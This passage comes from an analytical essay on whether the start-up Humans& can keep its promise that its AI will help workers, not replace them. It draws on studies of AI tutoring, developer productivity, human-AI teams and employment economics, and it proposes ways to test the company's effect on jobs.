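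In *We built the AI study tool every parent wants*, Naim (2026) writes that the same thing happened to his own company's product, which almost nobody used. He concludes that motivation comes from people. That conclusion suits his business, a marketplace for human tutors, but he has little reason to invent a failed product. In the SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, published in August, Stanford researchers similarly found that an AI tutor's effect depends as much on how teachers or parents fit it into a child's day as on the quality of the software. The Sierra Leone trial, where teachers led the sessions, fits this finding well.

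The evidence is better for AI that helps a human tutor. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes a trial with more than 700 tutors and 1,000 students, in which a language model suggested to some of the tutors what to say next. Students of the tutors who got suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if the tutor had a low rating. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. Humans& could try something similar by putting Ampersand Tutor in a chat with both the student and a teacher. The teacher would motivate the student, and the model would need to judge when to stay quiet.

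Whatever form Ampersand Tutor takes, the fair test is to compare it with GPT-6 Astra given good instructions, and then have students take an exam without any AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in exam scores, Humans& would need about 1,570 students in each group, and more if it assigned whole classes instead of individual students.

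## The promise to help workers rather than replace them

Humans& promises AI that helps people at work, and contrasts this with an industry that is trying to replace them. Peng left Anthropic partly over this. In TechCrunch's *Humans& thinks coordination is the next frontier for AI*, Zelikman described a product and a model "centered on communication and collaboration". The company's argument has four steps:

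1. The leading laboratories train models to work alone.
2. Models that work alone are mostly useful for replacing people.
3. A model trained to work with people makes their contribution more valuable.
4. Customers will pay for such a model.

SiliconANGLE reported a more modest promise at the launch, that the models would make workers more productive. Employers can still respond to higher productivity by employing fewer people.

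### From Engelbart to the Turing Trap

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report on how computers could help people deal with complex problems. In one of his examples, an architect designs a building on a screen while the computer works out the consequences of each change. In 1968 he demonstrated a working system that let him share a document with a colleague about 30 miles away.

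In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the economic case for helping workers rather than replacing them. He argued that workers lose bargaining power to the owners of machines that can imitate and replace them, but that their skills stay in demand when machines do things people can't. He also thought imitation was the less ambitious goal. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, people would have had plenty of pottery and tunics, but no vaccines. Yet he argued that engineers, executives and governments have too many reasons to prefer imitation. The United States, for example, generally taxes wages more heavily than investment in machines.

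In *Building pro-worker AI*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". They sort technologies into five types, and according to MIT Sloan, only the type that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. For example, a data centre technician who now interprets operating data and spots early signs of trouble has gained a new task. Creating new tasks is a stricter standard than raising output, and an assistant that only schedules meetings wouldn't meet it.

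### Models that work alone

Laboratories train models to work alone, and those models have improved very quickly. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. Half the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours.

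The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Those rates equal about 6 and about 95 of the 230 projects that the researchers keep private for scoring.

The percentage counts a $50 job the same as a $5,000 one. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, while the average was $633. If Fable had completed only the cheapest 41.3%, it would have done at most

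0.413 × $200 ÷ $633 = 13%

of the work by value. The real share could be much higher, but the headline figure doesn't settle it.

The index also leaves out the work Humans& is aiming at. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interaction with people or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, so a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could keep six colleagues on schedule for three months.

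The large laboratories also work on collaboration, so the difference Peng describes is one of emphasis. TechCrunch cited Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Gemini, which Google has built into its office software.

Whether a model that works alone replaces someone depends on how much of their job it can do. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) uses radiology to distinguish automating tasks from automating jobs. A developer can design an AI tool to automate part of radiology, but the rest of a radiologist's work still can't be automated. A freelancer hired for a single project has no other tasks in that job, so an agent that can do the project replaces the freelancer completely.

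### More output per person, fewer people

A tool can help everyone who uses it and still reduce how many people an employer hires. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

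By April 2026 the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the order. Part of that rise affected everyone in the same months, whether or not they used AI, so the researchers' main estimate of AI's own effect is a factor of 1.46. (A pull request is also only a rough measure of useful work.)

Suppose AI has this effect on a company with 100 developers:

people needed = amount of work the company can sell ÷ output per person

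| Amount of work the company can sell | Developers needed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68 |
| Up 20% | 82 |
| Up 46% | 100 |
| Doubled | 137 |

The tool is the same in every row, but about a third of the developers lose their jobs in the first row and the company hires 37 more in the last.

Demand usually grows when prices fall, and economists measure how strongly with the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% fall in price increases sales by about 2%. If wages are the only cost and the company passes all its savings on to customers,

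people after ÷ people before = (growth in output per person)^(elasticity − 1)

The company ends up with 83 developers if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, and 146 if it is 2. Employment falls whenever the elasticity is below 1. People don't buy twice as many tax returns when the price halves, so a helpful tool may threaten accountants' jobs more than programmers'.

At the company in the study, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, faster than output per developer, which implies that about 50% more people were writing code. They weren't necessarily new hires. Managers had the largest increase of any group, probably because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limits.

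Boris Cherny of Anthropic, which sells coding agents, is far more optimistic. He told Platformer that there could be 100 times as many people writing code, or directing agents that write it, as there are today. If each were only twice as productive as a current developer, demand for software would have to be 200 times what it is now.

### Coordination is paid work

Zelikman gave TechCrunch the example of choosing the company's logo. Someone had to gather everyone in a room and get each camp to explain what it wanted. In a larger organization, a project manager may be paid to do that, and an executive assistant may be paid to find a time when everyone is free. Boba already sends reminders and calendar invitations.

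TechCrunch reported that Humans& wants its product to connect the people in any organization, from a family to a business of 10,000. Suppose such a business has one manager for every eight employees, or 1,250 managers. If the software let each manager manage twelve people, the business would need only 833 managers, and the other 417 would lose their jobs. Humans& could still truthfully claim to have made 10,000 employees more productive.

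Cheaper coordination can also create jobs by making some projects profitable. If a project would bring in $50,000 but needs $40,000 of skilled work and $15,000 of coordination, it would lose $5,000, so nobody does it. If software cuts the coordination cost to $5,000, the project makes a $5,000 profit and creates $40,000 of paid work that would not otherwise have existed. This is the company's best argument on jobs, and the closest to what Acemoglu and colleagues mean by new tasks.

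Code review, in which one developer checks another's changes, shows both effects. As the number of pull requests tripled, the company shifted much of the checking to AI:

| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |

The total grew so much that people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 68 ÷ 89). The number of changes that received a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. So reviewers kept their work, but AI and quick approvals accounted for nearly all the growth. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which makes it harder to argue that the company should bring the human reviewers back.

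### People with AI, and AI by itself

Humans& needs people to add something that the AI can't do as well alone. On average, experiments have found the opposite. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 70th.

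Only 171 of those results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The researchers' earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern, with a gap of 0.23, mostly in experiments with older kinds of AI.

An example shows how both findings can be true. An AI judges 90% of insurance claims correctly, a clerk judges 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 63% of claims, only the AI on 27%, and only the clerk on 7%. If the clerk can't tell who is right when they disagree and picks at random, together they get

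63% + (27% + 7%) ÷ 2 = 80%

The clerk has improved by ten points, but the AI would have done better alone. To beat the AI, the clerk has to catch its mistakes without often overruling it when it is right. A clerk who overrules the AI on 5% of the claims that only the AI got right loses 1.35 points. To make up for that, the clerk has to correct the AI on 19% of the claims that only the clerk got right.

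Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people most on tasks where it outperformed them. Employers also have the least reason to keep people on those tasks.

The results don't rule out the company's argument, though. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which avoids the clerk's problem of choosing between two answers. A team's work is also easier to divide than a single judgment. The researchers warn that this finding is exploratory, because experiments with a division of labour may differ from the others in many ways, and the results varied enormously between experiments.

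Zelikman once thought automation was the way to free people's potential. By October 2025 he was arguing on the No Priors podcast that keeping people involved corrects errors and raises what AI can achieve. Humans& could test this by giving the same projects to teams without AI, to Ampersand alone, and to teams with Ampersand. If the teams with Ampersand did best, the company's promise to workers would look much stronger.

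### What a second colleague is worth

A 2024 experiment at Procter & Gamble, the household goods maker, tested whether AI makes colleagues more or less useful to each other. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 791 of the company's professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair combined a company researcher with someone from the commercial side. The participants spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, and experts who didn't know who had used AI graded the proposals.

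| | Quality, compared with one person without AI | Chance of a proposal in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A second colleague added 0.24 standard deviations without AI but only 0.02 with it. A manager who saw the second number would conclude that one employee with a chatbot can replace two employees without one. A 2024 paper on an earlier experiment has that conclusion in its title, *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*.

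The last column looks better for teams, since pairs with AI were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to produce an outstanding proposal. But a pair uses two people. If those two work separately with AI, the chance that at least one of them produces a top proposal is

1 − (1 − 0.077)² = 14.8%

which is almost the same. The company would then have to recognise the better proposal, and AI may not help with that. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37% of the time for people with AI.

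AI also made experience matter less. Among employees who rarely developed products, pairs without AI did barely better than individuals without it, but individuals with AI gained 0.32 standard deviations. This benefits newcomers more than the specialists whose advice they no longer need.

The experiment lasted one day and used strangers and an old general-purpose model, so it couldn't measure what colleagues gain from months of working together. Humans& can reasonably argue that a model trained for groups would do better, but to support that claim, the company would have to show that a second colleague adds clearly more than 0.02 when Ampersand is present.

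In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) compared pairs of people with pairs of one person and one AI agent. Their 2,234 participants made 11,024 advertisements for a research organization's report. People paired with AI made 50% more advertisements each, so an employer could get the same number with a third fewer people. Their advertisements had better text but worse images, and were more alike. When the researchers ran the advertisements on X, those from the two kinds of pair performed about equally well overall.

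One finding from the experiment is awkward for Humans&, because Zelikman wants the model's questions to feel like those of a friend or colleague. Friendly conversation went with higher productivity when both partners were human, but people who chatted more with the AI produced less and did worse work than those who stuck to the task. The researchers didn't control how people talked, so the chatting may not have caused the difference. The finding could also matter less in a group chat, where the friendliness between the human members is worth protecting.

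### What customers and investors pay for

Suppose a customer has ten employees who cost $100,000 a year each. One product automates two of the jobs and saves $200,000. Another makes all ten employees 20% more productive, which is also worth $200,000, but only if the customer can sell the extra work. If not, the customer can do the original amount of work with 8.3 people and save $167,000. Humans& can design a product to help people, but each customer decides whether to use it to employ fewer of them.

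The saving from a job cut is also easier to see, because it appears in the next budget. The benefits of better teamwork are spread over many people and may take a year to show up. That makes it harder for Humans& to charge a high price.

Spending at the company that He and colleagues studied gives the pitch some support. The company's bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Businesses will evidently pay a lot for a tool their staff use, even while the number of people writing code is growing, although this tool writes most of the code itself.

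On the earlier assumptions, investors would triple their money if seven million people paid $20 a month, or if only about 164,000 paid $856 a month. If the higher-paying customers want software that does the work for them, the company will be under pressure to sell it.

Charging per user could help Humans& keep this promise. If a customer cut its staff from 100 to 68, its payments to Humans& would also fall by 32%, so Humans& would have a reason to want those people to stay. If it charged per completed task instead, it would earn the same amount no matter how few people the customer employed.

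### How people received the pitch

Investors have been the warmest supporters of the promise. Scale Venture Partners praised the plan to strengthen how people work together "rather than just automating tasks away". Felicis compared the opportunity to inventions, such as the printing press, that helped people live and work together. Harik told The New York Times that many of the investors "are human" and care where humanity is going, though they will also want a return.

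LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman made a similar argument about coordination in the week of the launch, though he didn't discuss Humans& in the post TechCrunch quoted. He thinks companies waste AI on isolated trials when the larger gains lie in how teams share knowledge and run meetings. But he also expects employees to discover what should be "automated, compressed, or totally redesigned", so better coordination and automation may arrive together.

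Journalists were more doubtful. TechCrunch left open whether the promise was "just marketing speak", but thought the timing was good because companies were adopting agents without knowing how to organize work around them. Landymore's headline compared the company to a grinning wolf reassuring Little Red Riding Hood.

Suspicion of such promises has some history. *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a New York Times column reprinted in The Star, recalled technology executives who had insisted for years that they were "augmenting" workers while they tried to replace them. Its subject was Mechanize, a start-up whose three founders openly hope to automate most white-collar jobs. A promise to help workers is easy to make and hard to check, so it is weak evidence that a company means it.

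Economists who favour AI that helps workers rather than replacing them tend to doubt that the market will produce it unaided. At a panel reported by MIT Sloan, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School said AI could be "the most pro-worker or anti-worker experience in our lives", and called for people to set out a vision of the better outcome. According to the report, automation is the default without intervention. Acemoglu and Zana Buçinca, a researcher who is joining MIT Sloan, recommended reliable tools for particular occupations that also help workers develop their skills. Ampersand Tutor fits the advice about skills better than Boba does, because it is meant to leave the thinking to the student.

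TechCrunch also raised the possibility that a larger laboratory would buy Humans&, which could end the promise whatever the founders intended. The company replied that it had already turned away interested parties and did not want to be acquired.

### No published measure of jobs

Humans& has not published a measure of its effect on jobs. The goals that simulated people reach with Ampersand don't measure that effect, because a simulated employee can't be laid off after finishing a project early.

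Humans& could test whether its assistant helps workers or replaces them by offering a workplace version to a randomly chosen half of the businesses that want it, making the rest wait a year, and comparing how many people each group employs and what it pays them. Headcounts vary a lot for other reasons, so the test would need many businesses. If yearly headcount growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across businesses, the test would need about 250 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

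As a smaller first step, the company could ask each business customer, before the sale and again a year later, how many managers, assistants and other staff it employs, and publish the totals. Without a comparison group, the totals couldn't show what the software had caused, but they would show whether customers were buying it to help their staff or to operate with fewer.
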